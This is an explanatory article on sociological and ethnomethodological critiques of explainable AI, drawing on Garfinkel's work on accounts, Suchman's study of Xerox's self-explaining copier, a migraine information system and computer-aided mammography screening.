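# Ethnomethodological and sociological critiques of explainable AI

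## What explainable AI offers and what an account is

Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods meant to make an AI system's behaviour understandable to people. Computer scientists devised most of them for systems that learn from data, because the function such a system learns is often too large and complex for anyone to read. A hospital that uses such a system to flag at-risk patients, or a police force that uses one to forecast burglaries, gets a flag or a score, and XAI is supposed to add the reason.

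Sociologists were studying how people give reasons long before XAI existed. Ethnomethodologists, who study the methods people use to make their everyday activities orderly and recognisable to one another, have been prominent among those who find XAI's idea of explanation too narrow. In their view, an explanation is useful to the extent that it helps people at work make their decisions understandable and defensible to each other.

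The two fields use the same words for different things. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) called "explanation" a term that machine learning had re-purposed. They cited a 2017 check of a curated XAI reading list, which found that no paper on it used social-science research on explanation. It helps to take each vocabulary separately, starting with the technical one.

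### How XAI methods explain an output

The most common kind of explanation is feature attribution. Features are a model's inputs, and an attribution method gives each one a number for its contribution to the output. In a hypothetical example, a model scores patients' risk of returning to hospital within a month. The average patient scores 20 points, and three inputs move the score up or down from there.

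| Input | This patient | Average patient | Points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age in years | 75 | 60 | +0.4 | +6 |
| Admissions in the past year | 4 | 1 | +6 | +18 |
| Days of home nursing arranged | 5 | 3 | −2 | −4 |

The patient's score is 20 + 6 + 18 − 4 = 40, and her earlier admissions account for most of the distance from the average. Anyone who can multiply can check this. The model is simple enough to read directly, and the explanation is its arithmetic written out.

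Now suppose the hospital replaces the formula with a neural network that takes the same three inputs and also produces 40. The network contains many numerical values, but it has no "points per unit" column. Anyone who wants to know each input's contribution has to reconstruct it with a post-hoc explanation, which a method separate from the model produces after the output. LIME, a widely used tool, feeds the network many slightly altered versions of the patient's data and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs. SHAP, its best-known rival, replaces typical input values with the patient's actual values one at a time and measures how the output changes. It then averages the change for each input over every possible order of replacement. These averages are the inputs' contributions, and they add up to the difference between this patient's output and the average output, as the contributions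 in the table do.

Mittelstadt and colleagues describe two ways in which a single weight per feature can mislead, and illustrate both with an example from the AI researcher Tim Miller. First, a feature's importance can depend on how much its value changes. Someone who hears that a creature has six legs and four wings takes it for a bee. With three wings it is still a bee, presumably one that has lost a wing, but with two it may be a fly. Second, a judgement can depend on several features together. A spider needs both eight legs and no wings, and there is no obvious way to decide how much of that judgement to attribute to the legs.

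The same thing can happen on the ward. If the network adds 20 points only for patients who are both old and often admitted, averaging over orders gives 10 points to age and 10 to admissions. A nurse who reads "+10 for age" could reasonably conclude that age by itself raises the score, which it doesn't in this network.

For images, the usual form of attribution is a saliency map, an overlay that highlights the regions with the most influence on the prediction. On a chest X-ray, it might highlight the lower left lung, but the viewer would still have to work out what about that area mattered.

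A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the result. Suppose the hospital telephones every patient who scores 30 or more. This patient would have scored 28 and received no call if she had been admitted twice in the past year instead of four times, or if she had received eleven days of home nursing instead of five. Both explanations are true, but a discharge nurse could have arranged only the extra nursing. Which explanation is better depends on who is asking and why, not on the formula.

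All these examples are local explanations, which concern one output. A global explanation concerns how the system behaves overall. An example is a short decision tree of yes/no questions that imitates the network across all patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues see a trade-off between the simplicity of such an imitation, the range of cases it covers and its accuracy. They compare these imitations to Newtonian physics, which works well for most everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An engineer can rely on it if they know where it fails, but a layperson who is given an approximation as an explanation, without being told its limits, may think it describes how the whole system works. Mittelstadt and colleagues judged in 2019 that XAI research mostly avoided testing its approximations and finding where they fail.

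### How researchers usually evaluate explanations

Researchers also study how to evaluate explanations, and three approaches are common. One is to compute a score for faithfulness, which is how far an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. This involves no human readers. A typical test replaces the feature that the explanation ranks highest with a neutral value and measures how much the output changes. In the table, setting the patient's admissions to the average of one lowers the score by exactly the 18 points that the explanation attributes to them. For a neural network, researchers repeat this over many cases and compare the result with the effect of replacing features at random. A known weakness of the test is that the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. If a grey square covers part of an X-ray, the output may change because the picture is odd,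 not because the covered part mattered.

Another approach is to show participants outputs with their explanations and ask them to rate how clear or satisfying the explanations are and how much they trust the system. These ratings are easy to collect and useful for learning how participants received an explanation, but participants can also rate a false explanation highly.

Laboratory tasks measure performance instead of opinion. Participants may study some explanations and then predict the system's output for a new case. In other tasks, they make decisions with the system's advice, some with explanations and some without, and the researcher counts how often each group is right and how often it rejects bad advice. This is closer to actual use. Still, the participant usually works alone on cases that someone else selected, with a correct answer known in advance, and no colleague later asks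 her to explain her decision.

In *Holding AI to Account*, the sociologists Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022) complain that research on trustworthy AI typically deals with one user in front of one system, leaving out the user's colleagues, and that few studies had assessed whether XAI techniques fit real-world requirements. Their alternative starts from a body of work more than sixty years old.

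### Accounts, and what "accountable" means

Harold Garfinkel, a sociologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, founded ethnomethodology and set it out in *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967). He had already explained the name in *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures (1959)*, a conference paper not published in full until 2019 (Garfinkel, 2019). Anthropologists used "ethnomedicine" for what members of a society know and accept as medical fact. Ethnomethodology would likewise concern people's own methods of establishing what is a fact and what is a sensible decision, whether those people are jurors, business executives, children or physicists.

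The idea went against the sociology of its day. *On "Technomethodology"* (Dourish and Button, 1998) contrasts it with the view of Talcott Parsons, then the dominant theorist in America, that people achieve a stable social order by acting on shared rules and norms. Garfinkel wanted to know how people bring that order about on each occasion, and how everyone else present can tell what they are doing.

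For Garfinkel, an account is whatever people say, write or show that makes an action understandable as the action it is. An action is accountable when others can see, understand and report it. In ordinary English, "accountable" has to do with blame and responsibility, and Dourish and Button report that this double meaning has caused much confusion among designers of computer systems. In a pharmacy queue, for example, a woman who stands behind the last person is accountable in Garfinkel's sense because everyone can see that she is queuing, though nobody will ask her to answer for it. A man who walks straight to the counter is also accountable in this sense, because everyone can see that he is pushing in. He may also be accountable in the everyday sense, because he may have to answer for it.

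Two further terms describe how accounts work. Indexicality means that the sense of an expression depends on its setting. A line in a patient's file that reads "seen, no change" is clear to the nurse who wrote the previous line but means almost nothing to a stranger. Reflexivity means that an account is part of the setting it describes. In Dourish and Button's example, "hello" is a greeting at the start of a conversation, and saying it there gets the conversation going; elsewhere it can be a call for attention or a howl of derision. Similarly, the line in the file reports the doctor's visit and also completes it as a piece of clinic work that the next shift can build on.

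### Bad records kept for good reasons

Garfinkel learned how much a file can depend on its setting when he tried to use a clinic's files for research. He and Egon Bittner studied how the psychiatric outpatient clinic at UCLA selected applicants for treatment. They planned a cohort analysis that would start with everyone who applied and count how many remained after each stage of intake, assessment and treatment. They intended to get the information from the clinic's application forms and case folders, and from a form they added to the folders to track each patient's progress.

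The researchers had easy access and a sound method, but the folders lacked much of the data they needed. Garfinkel (2000), in *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten*, the German translation of his chapter on the study, gives the figures for 661 cases. Coders could read the patient's sex directly from the file in 99.5% of cases, age in 91.2%, occupation in 39.0% and education in 35.3%. Income, birthplace and work history were missing so often that the researchers gave up on them. Of 47 items about dealings between applicants and staff, coders could fill in 18 for 90% of cases and 20 for at most 30%. The researchers got these results even after replacing their original coders with sociology graduates and encouraging the graduates to make inferences.

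Garfinkel called the gaps in the files "normal, natural troubles", which arose because staff followed what they took to be the right way of doing things at the clinic. He considered carelessness the least interesting explanation. The same gaps turned up in other clinics and survived attempts at reform. They arose partly because some information takes longer to collect. Staff can note a patient's age and sex almost at a glance, but they have to interview the patient to get a work history. More money for clerks would not have solved the problem, however, because staff who fill in forms for an archive are collecting information for purposes that nobody can yet name. Clinicians also regarded paperwork as less worthy than clinical work, and they had reason to be careful about what they wrote, since no one could predict when a file might be used to check up on them.

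Garfinkel distinguishes two ways of reading the folders. They were plainly defective as actuarial records, from which an outsider could compile statistics, but adequate as records of a therapeutic contract between clinic and patient. Staff assembled them in case someone later had to show that clinic and patient had dealt with each other as they should. In the passage that Procter and colleagues quote at length, Garfinkel lists what a reader of this kind knows: the people the record concerns, the people who wrote in it, how the clinic operates, a shared history with patients and colleagues, and the clinic's ways of reading records. A reader with this knowledge can piece together what happened from a few scattered notes.

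The percentages show what researchers could not find in the folders, but they do not measure how well staff coped with the same folders. The claim that the files were adequate for staff rests on Garfinkel's description of what a competent reader knows. The description is plausible, and most people who have worked in an office will recognise it. If it is right, extra fields on a form would have helped the researchers without necessarily making the record any better for the staff.

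Procter and colleagues trace the idea of organisational accountability to this study. The term means showing colleagues and the organisation that a decision was made properly. An account must satisfy people who know the organisation's procedures and its sense of how to do things right, and a member of the public may learn nothing from an account that a colleague finds complete. Bittner developed the point in a 1965 paper, observing that members of an organisation explain what they do by appealing to what any member knows about the place and its interests. He called this practice "gambits of compliance". Members can also appeal to the organisation's overall purpose when particular rules seem to conflict. A hospital clerk who admits a patient before the form is complete might explain that patients come first there, and colleagues will accept this if it matches their own understanding of the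 hospital.

In a setting like this, the two senses of "accountable" are more closely related than the pharmacy queue example suggests. A note in a folder makes the clinician's action understandable to the next reader, and the same note may later be used as evidence of who was to blame. The two senses are still worth distinguishing, because a person can fully understand a decision and still hold its maker responsible for it.

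### Sense made from random answers

Garfinkel came close to testing how much readers could do with hardly any record at all. He recruited ten undergraduates with the story that the Department of Psychiatry was exploring alternatives to psychotherapy as a way of giving advice on personal problems. Each student met an experimenter posing as a counsellor in training, described the background to a serious problem, and then asked the experimenter at least ten yes-or-no questions.

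The "counsellor" sat in the next room and replied over an intercom after a standard pause. Between questions, the student disconnected the intercom and privately recorded comments on the latest answer. Garfinkel had chosen the answers beforehand using a table of random numbers. Half the answers were yes and half were no, and students who asked the same number of questions received the same series. Afterwards, each student summed up the exchange and gave an interview.

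One of them was a Jewish student who had been dating a non-Jewish girl for two months, to his father's unspoken displeasure. He asked whether he should go on seeing her. The answer was no, and he reflected that an outsider might see things he could not. Later he asked whether he should continue if his father told him to go ahead without really meaning it. The answer was yes, which surprised him, and he put it down to the adviser's not knowing his father. When he was told not to ask the girl to change her religion if they married, he was "stymied", but he carried on. In his summary he said that the answers had "a lot of meaning to me" and were perhaps what he would have expected from someone who fully understood the situation.

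Another student was failing physics. Early on, he was told that he could improve his study habits and had enough incentive to get a degree. A few questions later, he was told that he could not develop good habits, would not get the degree and should leave the university. He was also told that he would receive an Air Force commission, although he had just explained that he needed a degree for it. He concluded that further study was pointless and that he should pursue the commission, "but how I don't know".

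All ten students got through the session without difficulty. They heard each reply as an answer to the question they had asked, and if it did not fit, they revised their idea of what the question had been. They let puzzling answers stand in case later ones cleared them up. When two answers conflicted, they assumed that the adviser had learned more in the meantime, had changed his mind, or did not know enough about the circumstances. More students considered that there might be a trick than tested for one, and suspicion faded when an answer made good sense, especially when it agreed with what the student already thought. Even those who suspected deceit found it hard to treat the answers as random and began to see a pattern of deceit in them. When the students learned the truth, they were "intensely chagrined", and all of them were surprised at how much of the advice they had supplied themselves.

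Garfinkel called what they were doing the documentary method of interpretation, a term he took from the sociologist Karl Mannheim. A person treats what they observe as evidence of an underlying pattern, and uses the supposed pattern to interpret the evidence. He thought people, including sociologists, do this constantly, and he designed the experiment to exaggerate it.

The experiment had only ten students and no comparison group whose adviser actually listened. The students also had good reasons for trust, since they were in a university department, with a trained adviser and a serious purpose. We can't infer from the experiment how often people would accept meaningless answers, or whether they would act on them the next day. But it does show that a person can find answers relevant, thoughtful and helpful when they have no connection with the problem. This is a problem for anyone who evaluates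 explanations by user ratings, since several of these students would surely have given high marks.

### Three kinds of account

The students had to fit the answers to their problems themselves because the man at the other end did none of that work. In ordinary conversation, speakers do much of it by shaping what they say to fit the particular person they are addressing. Harvey Sacks, who founded the study of conversation as an orderly activity, called this recipient design. For example, if a nurse telephones the patient from the earlier example, a colleague who asks why might be told "four admissions since January". The patient's daughter, who picks up the phone, might be told that the ward likes to check how people are getting on at home. Both accounts are true, but neither would suit the other listener.

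Speakers also find out whether they have been understood. If the daughter sounds alarmed and asks whether the test results were bad, the nurse can tell that the daughter has misunderstood and can try again. Repair means noticing and fixing a failure of understanding, and it is so routine in conversation that people seldom remark on it.

Procter and colleagues use these ideas to sort accounts into formal, situated and natural ones. A formal account is a general record usable in many situations, such as minutes, a script or a written procedure. Its strength is that the same text can reach people who were not present and remain available a year later. But its author cannot foresee every situation in which someone will consult it, and it is hard to adapt to a particular one. Even a formal record, as in Garfinkel's clinic, makes full sense only to people who know how its writers work.

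A situated account is an explanation fitted to one person and moment. Someone may ask for it, as the nurse's colleague did. People may also offer one unasked because they suspect that others have misread what they are doing, or give a running commentary as they act. Such accounts are easier to understand because they fit the immediate need, and they can be repaired if they fail. But giving one takes skill, because the person has to notice that somebody needs an explanation, grasp what is going on locally, and know what kind of answer would suit. Nurses do this without much thought, but each of these is a hard problem for the designer of an AI system.

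A natural account is an action so ordinary that it needs no explanation. Nobody on a ward asks why a nurse is taking a temperature. This kind of account takes the least effort, and trust comes with it, since everyone assumes that the others see the situation as they do. But it works only among people who share the competence to recognise what is going on. Some of that competence is common to nearly everyone, and some belongs only to trained groups such as radiologists, who see things in a mammogram that other people cannot, and who have had to use the same training to make sense of computer prompts on those images. When people lack the competence, or something unexpected happens, they need a situated account.

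A local explanation is usually not a situated account, although the technical categories are easy to confuse with these ones. The list of contributions in the table is local because it concerns a single patient. But the ward nurse, the daughter and a hospital lawyer would all receive the same list, whenever they looked, and would have no way to indicate that they had not understood it. In that respect it is more like the minutes of a meeting than a conversation. Procter and colleagues regard formal accountability as the easiest kind for XAI to achieve and natural accountability as perhaps the ideal.

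They also contrast clinicians with online shoppers, who can accept or ignore the explanation for a recommended product. When an AI system proposes a diagnosis, the clinician must account for whatever she decides to do, and the system's explanation becomes material for that account. If the account does not hold up, her standing with colleagues and the hospital suffers.

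## A photocopier and a migraine adviser that were built to explain

Computer programs gave reasons for their conclusions well before neural networks came into wide use. Expert systems were among the most successful AI programs of the early 1980s. Their designers wrote down the rules they thought human experts followed, and the programs applied them. Suppose one of these programs contains the rule that throbbing pain on one side of the head, together with nausea, suggests migraine. When it proposes migraine, it can print the rule and the two symptoms that satisfied it. This explanation needs no post-hoc reconstruction, and it is faithful because the rule produced the conclusion.

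Buchanan, Moore and colleagues noted in *An intelligent interactive system for delivering individualized information to patients* (1995) that "explanation" in medical computing usually meant a printout of this kind. Clinicians read these printouts to check how the program had arrived at a diagnosis or treatment.

Anthropologists studied two rule-based systems, one that helped office workers use a photocopier and one that told patients about their migraines. The copier's instructions were correct, but people still could not follow them. The migraine system gave patients medical information, but they often most wanted to know something else. Neither problem was due to a lack of faithfulness.

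### A copier with an expert inside

Xerox had a commercial reason to want a copier that explained itself. A machine with many functions has little advantage if customers can use only the three or four that a competitor's machine also has. More detailed instructions tended to overwhelm people. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, repeats a story that someone proposed a second set of instructions to explain the first. The company instead tried an "expert help system", a program designed by Richard Fikes at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and attached to a large copier.

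Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the same centre, studied this system for her thesis, which became a book in 1987. She had already spent about 20 hours in offices watching newcomers use the same copier with written instructions. Users had complained that it was "too complicated", which puzzled the designers, since even a complex photocopier is a fairly simple machine. Suchman recounts in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985) that the users were visibly confused, and she was confused too. She decided she needed video.

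She noticed that "self-explanatory" had acquired two meanings. In the older sense, a tool is self-explanatory if people can work out what its designer intended just by examining it. The help system was meant to be self-explanatory in a newer, more ambitious sense. Like a good coach, it would give each instruction in response to what the user had just done. In Procter and colleagues' terms, Xerox wanted to replace a formal account, the manual, with situated ones.

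To do this, the system needed a way to tell what the user was doing. It first displayed questions about the originals and the copies the user wanted, such as whether the document was bound. It used the answers to select a plan, a fixed series of steps for that job. The designers assumed that anyone following the instructions was also following the plan, so from then on the system treated each change in the copier's state as progress through the plan.

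After each change, the program started at the last step of the plan and checked whether its conditions held. If the copier could not print because a cover was open, for example, the program went back to the step that would close the cover and displayed that instruction. This avoided some needless repetition. One pair of users found that their original was larger than standard paper and restarted the job with a reduction setting. Because the cover was still closed, the program skipped the instructions for opening the copier and placing the page, and soon displayed the instruction to press the start button, as one of the users had predicted.

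Later, the same method caused the same pair trouble. They wanted two-sided copies of a bound document, but the copier's automatic feeder took only loose sheets, so they first had to copy the document page by page to make a loose master. They did this, then started again to correct the page order. To them, this was still the same job, so they left the document described as "bound", and the program went back to the instructions for copying a bound document. One of the users thought it would carry on "after it realizes that we've done all that". When nothing happened, they tried opening and closing part of the copier to fool it. Eventually they went back to the opening questions and changed "bound" to "not bound", which was true of the pages they now had.

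The program had no record of what users had done before. Sensors registered when someone opened or closed a cover or put paper in certain trays, and the program also received the choices users made on the screen. It had no access to what they said, read, looked at or pointed to. It could not detect the print on a page, or even whether there was a document on the glass.

### One instruction and two lids

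Suchman filmed people who had never used the system. She gave them tasks she knew were hard for newcomers and left them alone with the machine. Some worked in pairs, which she encouraged because two people sharing a task have to tell each other what they think is going on. She set out each transcript in four columns: what the users did that the machine could not detect, what they did that it could, what the machine then displayed or did, and the designer's reason for that response. This layout let her see where the users' understanding differed from the plan.

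One of the most instructive failures involved two parts of the copier that a person might call a lid. To copy a bound document, users unlatched a large section of the copier's top, the Bound Document Aid, and lifted it to reach the glass. The copier had a smaller document cover inside, which they had to slide over the page. The table shows how one pair of users made the mistake and recovered from it.

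| What the users did | What they took it to mean | State of the copier | Instruction on the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifted the large section | They could now reach the glass | Large section open | Place the original on the glass and slide the document cover left |
| Pushed the large section down | They had closed the "document cover" | Large section closed, document cover still open | Pull the latch and lift the large section |
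| Read the display | This was a new instruction, so they must have closed the cover correctly | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Read it again and lifted the large section a second time | They had done this before and should repeat it | Large section open | Place the original on the glass and slide the document cover left |
| Found the small cover and slid it across | This was the document cover | Document cover closed | Press the start button |

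The program worked throughout as its designer intended. The large section had to be open for this job but was closed, so the program displayed the instruction for opening it. The users saw the display change and took this to mean they had succeeded. One told the other that she must have closed the cover correctly, although the other said she hadn't slid anything and had "just banged it down".

Their reading was sensible, because it is how people interpret each other. If we do what someone asks and they go on to something else, we assume they are satisfied. If they repeat themselves, we assume we have misunderstood, and they usually rephrase the request to help us. If we undo something they asked for, they don't repeat the instruction without mentioning that we undid it. Suchman argues that new users failed to recognise the loop because nothing like it happens in conversation.

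Her transcripts show two other pairs in the same loop. One pair went over the instructions, found they had done every step and concluded that the machine would do the rest by itself. When it did nothing, they noticed the displayed reason for opening the large section, which was to let users place the document on the glass. Every user saw this text, but they read it as a comment on their own document and decided that the document must be in the wrong position. The other pair chose "Change task description", apparently hoping for a new step, and got the opening questions again. When they asked for help, the program offered help with those questions.

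Garfinkel's students had found advice in random answers in much the same way. Suchman compares his experiment with DOCTOR, a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords in what people typed and rearranging their sentences into replies. People assumed that its odder replies had a therapeutic purpose. When the copier's users guessed wrong, however, they could see the result, because they got no copies.

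### Plans as maps

Suchman said she was interested in the idea behind the copier, not in criticising this particular machine. The idea was common in cognitive science, the study of the mind as a kind of computer. On that view, people act by carrying out plans in their heads, and understanding what someone is doing means recognising their plan. The help system applied this idea by attributing a plan to the user and interpreting every opened cover in terms of it.

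She contrasts this with an account of two styles of navigation. A European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with a destination and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and whatever else comes up on the way. At any time he can point to where he is going, but he can't describe his course. Suchman claims that all action, even planned action, is basically like the Trukese navigator's.

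She accepts that people make plans and find them useful. She compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the landscape because the traveller can look at the landscape too. A plan is therefore one resource people draw on when they act, along with their circumstances. It helps them think ahead and, afterwards, give a sensible account of what they did, but it doesn't determine what they do from one moment to the next.

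Instructions are incomplete in the same way. "Slide the document cover" works for someone who can tell which part of the copier is the document cover. The display included a picture of the cover, and the designers could have added a description, but the user would still have to match either one to the machine. A second set of instructions, as in the joke, would have needed interpreting too.

The films are good evidence for this claim about instructions. They are weaker evidence for the claim about action in general, because a defender of the older view could say that the users had plans and the program guessed them badly. The films also show only a small number of newcomers, so they can't establish how often such breakdowns happened or how quickly they stopped as people got used to the machine.

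### What migraine patients wanted to know

The team behind the migraine project, at the University of Pittsburgh, first tried to find out what users needed. The team included computer scientists, a neurologist and an anthropologist, Diana Forsythe. They wanted to improve the flow of information from doctors to patients, which earlier research had found to be poor. In one study of 21 medical conversations, doctors asked 91% of the 771 questions.

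The team spent 70 hours watching consultations at seven sites in the Pittsburgh area. They observed 78 neurology patients, 29 of whom had headaches, and recorded 36 of the consultations. They also held interviews away from the clinic with four men and eight women who had migraine, to learn about concerns that patients might not raise with a doctor.

Buchanan and colleagues found that patients typically knew a great deal about migraine from living with it, although the neurologists had told the team that sufferers knew little and most needed textbook information on the physiology and the drugs. The team listed 166 things that patients wanted to know and proposed an order of urgency. The most urgent question was whether the headaches were a sign of something like a stroke or a brain tumour. Patients next wanted to make sense of the condition in terms of what they knew about their own bodies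 and lives, such as their eating habits. After that, they wanted to know what they would have to do about it, including whether they could work and drive, and then why it was happening to them. Questions about what a migraine is and how the drugs work came last.

Patients often didn't ask their doctors the most urgent question. Some returned to it with every bad attack, because this one might be different from all those they had survived. The team's ranking of this question as the most urgent is a hypothesis drawn from a few dozen people in one area, and the team did not know how much individuals varied. Still, it is hard to see how the neurologists could have learned about a fear that patients didn't mention.

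### What the prototype told them

The prototype first showed the patient a series of questions on a screen, on average about 50 of a possible 104. Patients answered most of them by ticking boxes, and could also click on a drawing of a head to show where it hurt. The program turned the answers into a summary for the doctor and a "patient model", a stored description it used to adapt its explanations. After the consultation, the doctor or a nurse entered the diagnosis and the prescription.

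The program then produced an information sheet of one or two screens, which the patient could take home on paper. The sheet first addressed the fear of a life-threatening illness and then explained how to follow the treatment. Patients could click on highlighted phrases to ask for more, and the program recorded the explanations it had already given so that it could explain the point differently.

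Every piece of text served a goal that the designers had expressed as an effect on the patient, such as "make the hearer believe that the diagnosis is migraine". To achieve this goal, the program listed the typical signs of migraine and pointed out which of them the patient had reported. It then mentioned any less typical symptoms that also fitted, and added that migraine often runs in families.

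This is very different from printing out a chain of rules for a clinician, largely because of the fieldwork. The fieldwork led the team to drop their original idea of a conventional tutoring system and to put reassurance at the start of every patient's sheet, even for patients who would never have asked for it. The team also learned that doctors sort the drugs into "prophylactic", "abortive" and "analgesic", words that patients generally don't use.

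Forsythe nevertheless became a critic of the system she had worked on. In *New bottles, old wine*, Forsythe (1996) wrote about its "hidden cultural assumptions", a phrase from her subtitle. The team's own description of the design, published the year before with her as a co-author, shows several ways in which the doctors' view of relevant knowledge entered the system.

One was the material in the sheet, which the designers based partly on the fieldwork but also on samples that the team's doctor had written and on leaflets from local hospitals and clinics. Another was the interview, because individual doctors could remove questions from it, and whatever they removed was then missing from the patient model. The team also described its task as helping patients turn formal medical knowledge into something they could use in their own lives, partly because this seemed to make them more likely to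 follow their treatment. Patients' own knowledge mattered in this scheme mainly as a guide to how to present the medical message.

The migraine adviser was also meant to make the patient believe the diagnosis. Buchanan and colleagues report that migraine can be hard to diagnose, that no laboratory test distinguishes it from several other kinds of headache, and that about half of patients get too little relief from their first treatment. A patient could therefore have good reason to doubt the diagnosis. But the procedure for explaining it selected only symptoms that fitted migraine and had no step for mentioning any that pointed to something else, so the sheet could be entirely true and still one-sided.

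Many patients may want this. Someone who fears a brain tumour may be glad to learn why the doctor thinks it is migraine. But the explanation supports a decision the doctor has already made and gives the patient little help in questioning it.

### Would better sensors or a better patient model have helped?

An engineer could reply that both systems were crude. They relied on hand-written rules and had little information about their users, only readings from a few sensors in the copier and some ticked boxes in the migraine program. On this view, we can learn from their failures about the technology of the time, but not much about explanation.

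The reply is largely right about the two lids. Fixing that loop might not even have required a new sensor. After displaying the instruction about the document cover, the program could have checked whether the large section closed next and, if so, displayed a warning that this was the wrong part.

Another pair wanted four copies of an unbound document with several pages. They thought the copier took one page at a time, so they put only the first page in the automatic feeder, and the copier made four copies of it. One of them asked, "So it made four of the first?" and looked at the display, which showed that the copies were done. She put in the second page. The program could detect only that there was paper in the feeder, and it displayed an instruction to remove the original. Suchman concedes in a footnote that a designer could easily imagine a test for more than one page. But she adds that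 the test would substitute for what any onlooker could learn by listening to the users, and would work better for some misunderstandings than for others.

It would not have worked for a pair who wanted five copies of a bound document and found one in the tray. That copy was a page of an unbound master, which they had to finish before the copier could make the five. The copier was working correctly, so there was no fault for a sensor to detect. The users had misunderstood what the copier would do, and they had said aloud what they expected. A machine that could follow their conversation, or ask them what was the matter as a chatbot can, might have corrected them.

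Suchman's criticism of the copier therefore weakens as machines get better access to what their users do and say. Her more general point holds, because no designer can settle in advance what an instruction will mean to everyone who reads it. People can't do that either, but they manage by noticing and repairing misunderstandings, and a designer can try to build a machine that does more of this. Dourish and Button later addressed a related problem by proposing that software give accounts of its own behaviour.

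Forsythe's criticism would still apply if the program had a better patient model. The team's paper includes a sample summary for a 36-year-old woman whose headaches began in her teens. It lists the trigger as "emotional stress", without describing the stress. With details of that stress and of her work, family and fears, the program could have used better examples and a more reassuring tone, and it would probably have been more convincing. But its goal would still have been to convince her of what the doctor had entered. To change that, the team would have had to give the program different goals, such as helping her judge whether the diagnosis fitted her experience, or passing her questions on to the doctor. The summary the doctor received had headings for her pain, medicines and family history, but none for what she wanted to know.

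## Unexplained prompts and team decisions in breast cancer care

In the 1990s, researchers in Britain began studying programs that marked suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Unlike Xerox's copier and the Pittsburgh migraine adviser, these programs gave no explanations, so radiologists had to work out for themselves what a mark was for before deciding whether to call the woman back for tests.

Ethnographers watched radiologists use these programs, while engineers and psychologists measured how the marks affected the radiologists' decisions. Some of the ethnographers, including Rob Procter and Mark Rouncefield, later made this the central case in *Holding AI to Account*, which argues that the tool failed partly because it lacked explanations. We can check that argument against the measurements.

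### Two readers and a form

At that time, the UK breast screening programme invited women aged 50 to 64 every three years for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. A reader, usually a radiologist, examined the films and decided whether the woman should come back for tests. The programme recalled 6.4% of women after a first screening and 3.0% after later ones, and most of them turned out not to have cancer.

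In *Computer-Aided Mammography*, Hartswood and Procter (2000) describe six months of fieldwork in two Scottish and four English screening centres. They spent two months in one centre and a week in each of the others. All six centres had agreed to take part in trials of a computer tool, so they may not have been typical.

Mammogram readers look for clusters of tiny calcium specks, dense patches with blurred edges, lines that radiate from a centre, and differences between the two breasts. Any of these can be harmless. Arteries also calcify, dust or talcum powder can look like calcium on the film, and healthy breasts are often asymmetrical.

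To tell the difference, readers compare two views of each breast, one from above and one at a slant. A patch that shows up in only one view is probably a composite shadow, which appears when layers of normal tissue overlap. Readers also use a magnifying glass and measure features with their fingers or a pen. Sometimes they cover part of a film with another film to concentrate on the rest, as Slack, Procter and colleagues (2010) note in *Suspicious Minds*. They call this close examination "undressing" a feature.

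The anthropologist Charles Goodwin called this kind of skill professional vision, a trained, shared way of seeing relevant features in material such as an X-ray. Because the skill is shared, colleagues can hold each other to it. Readers don't have time to examine every part of every film in equal detail, but their colleagues expect them to notice what an experienced person would notice and to settle doubts in the accepted way, for instance by checking the other view.

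Two readers normally examine each case, and they communicate through a paper form with a simple drawing of the breasts. The radiographer who takes the X-rays starts the form and notes anything relevant the woman has mentioned, such as a pain her doctor thinks is muscular. On a form that Procter and colleagues reproduce, the first reader wrote "new". The second added "BT I think, HRT related", meaning the feature was probably normal breast tissue affected by hormone replacement therapy.

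In two of the six centres, first readers also left notes about features they had decided were harmless. Hartswood and Procter give several examples.

| Note | Meaning | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| B | Benign | None |
| BT | Breast tissue | None, beyond saying what the feature is |
| Comp CC Ok | A composite shadow | It does not appear in the view from above |
| NRC | No real change | It looks the same as on earlier films |

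A note like "B" works because the second reader has the same films and training, and can usually see why a colleague thought the feature harmless. Readers write more when the reason is less obvious, and they add "I think" or a question mark when they are unsure. The notes are an example of recipient design, since a patient who read them would learn almost nothing.

The second reader can tell from even a bare "B" that the first reader saw the feature. One radiologist told the researchers that this was the point of leaving messages. Without a message, the second reader may wonder whether the first dismissed a faint patch or missed it.

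Readers also used each other's decisions to check their own performance. One compared his decisions with the first reader's. When they disagreed about a feature, he had usually seen and dismissed it, but about a quarter of the time he had overlooked it. Another, just back from maternity leave, asked a colleague to read all her cases too. Hartswood, Procter and colleagues studied how practices like these help keep readers' performance acceptable in *Performance management in breast screening* (2002).

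But a colleague's opinion can also lead a reader astray. One radiologist said second readers sometimes drop a recall because the first reader thought it was nothing. Some second readers try not to look at the first decision until they have made their own, and one of the six centres hid it from them. So the notes make readers more accountable to each other, in Garfinkel's sense, but can make their judgements less independent.

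The form remains on file in case anyone later questions the decision. Procter and colleagues compare this with Garfinkel's clinic, where the folders were adequate for colleagues but useless for statistics. Screening staff also write for colleagues, but they know outsiders may reopen the record, so it has to make sense to people who weren't there.

### Two tools that marked areas without explaining them

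Hartswood and Procter were on the team developing PROMAM, a research prototype. It printed a small copy of the mammogram, with an irregular outline around each possible cluster of calcium specks and an ellipse around each possible lump. R2 ImageChecker was a California company's commercial product, which the US Food and Drug Administration had approved in 1998.

The developers of both tools intended the marks to draw attention to signs that a tired or distracted reader might overlook. A mark meant only that the reader should look at that area, not that the area was probably cancerous, and the lack of a mark didn't mean that an area was healthy.

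The studies of these two tools are easy to confuse. The radiologists whom Procter and colleagues quote were probably using the commercial product, ImageChecker. Procter and colleagues call the tool in their central example a prototype, as the same three authors did in an earlier, shorter paper, Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2020), *Accounts, Accountability and Agency for Safe and Ethical AI*. But both papers cite a study of ImageChecker, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, as a source for what they report about the tool.

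One of these radiologists looks at a whole row of marks and says that "they're all on innocent things". This is an example of professional vision, because the radiologist examines what is under each mark, recognises it as harmless and can say so to a colleague.

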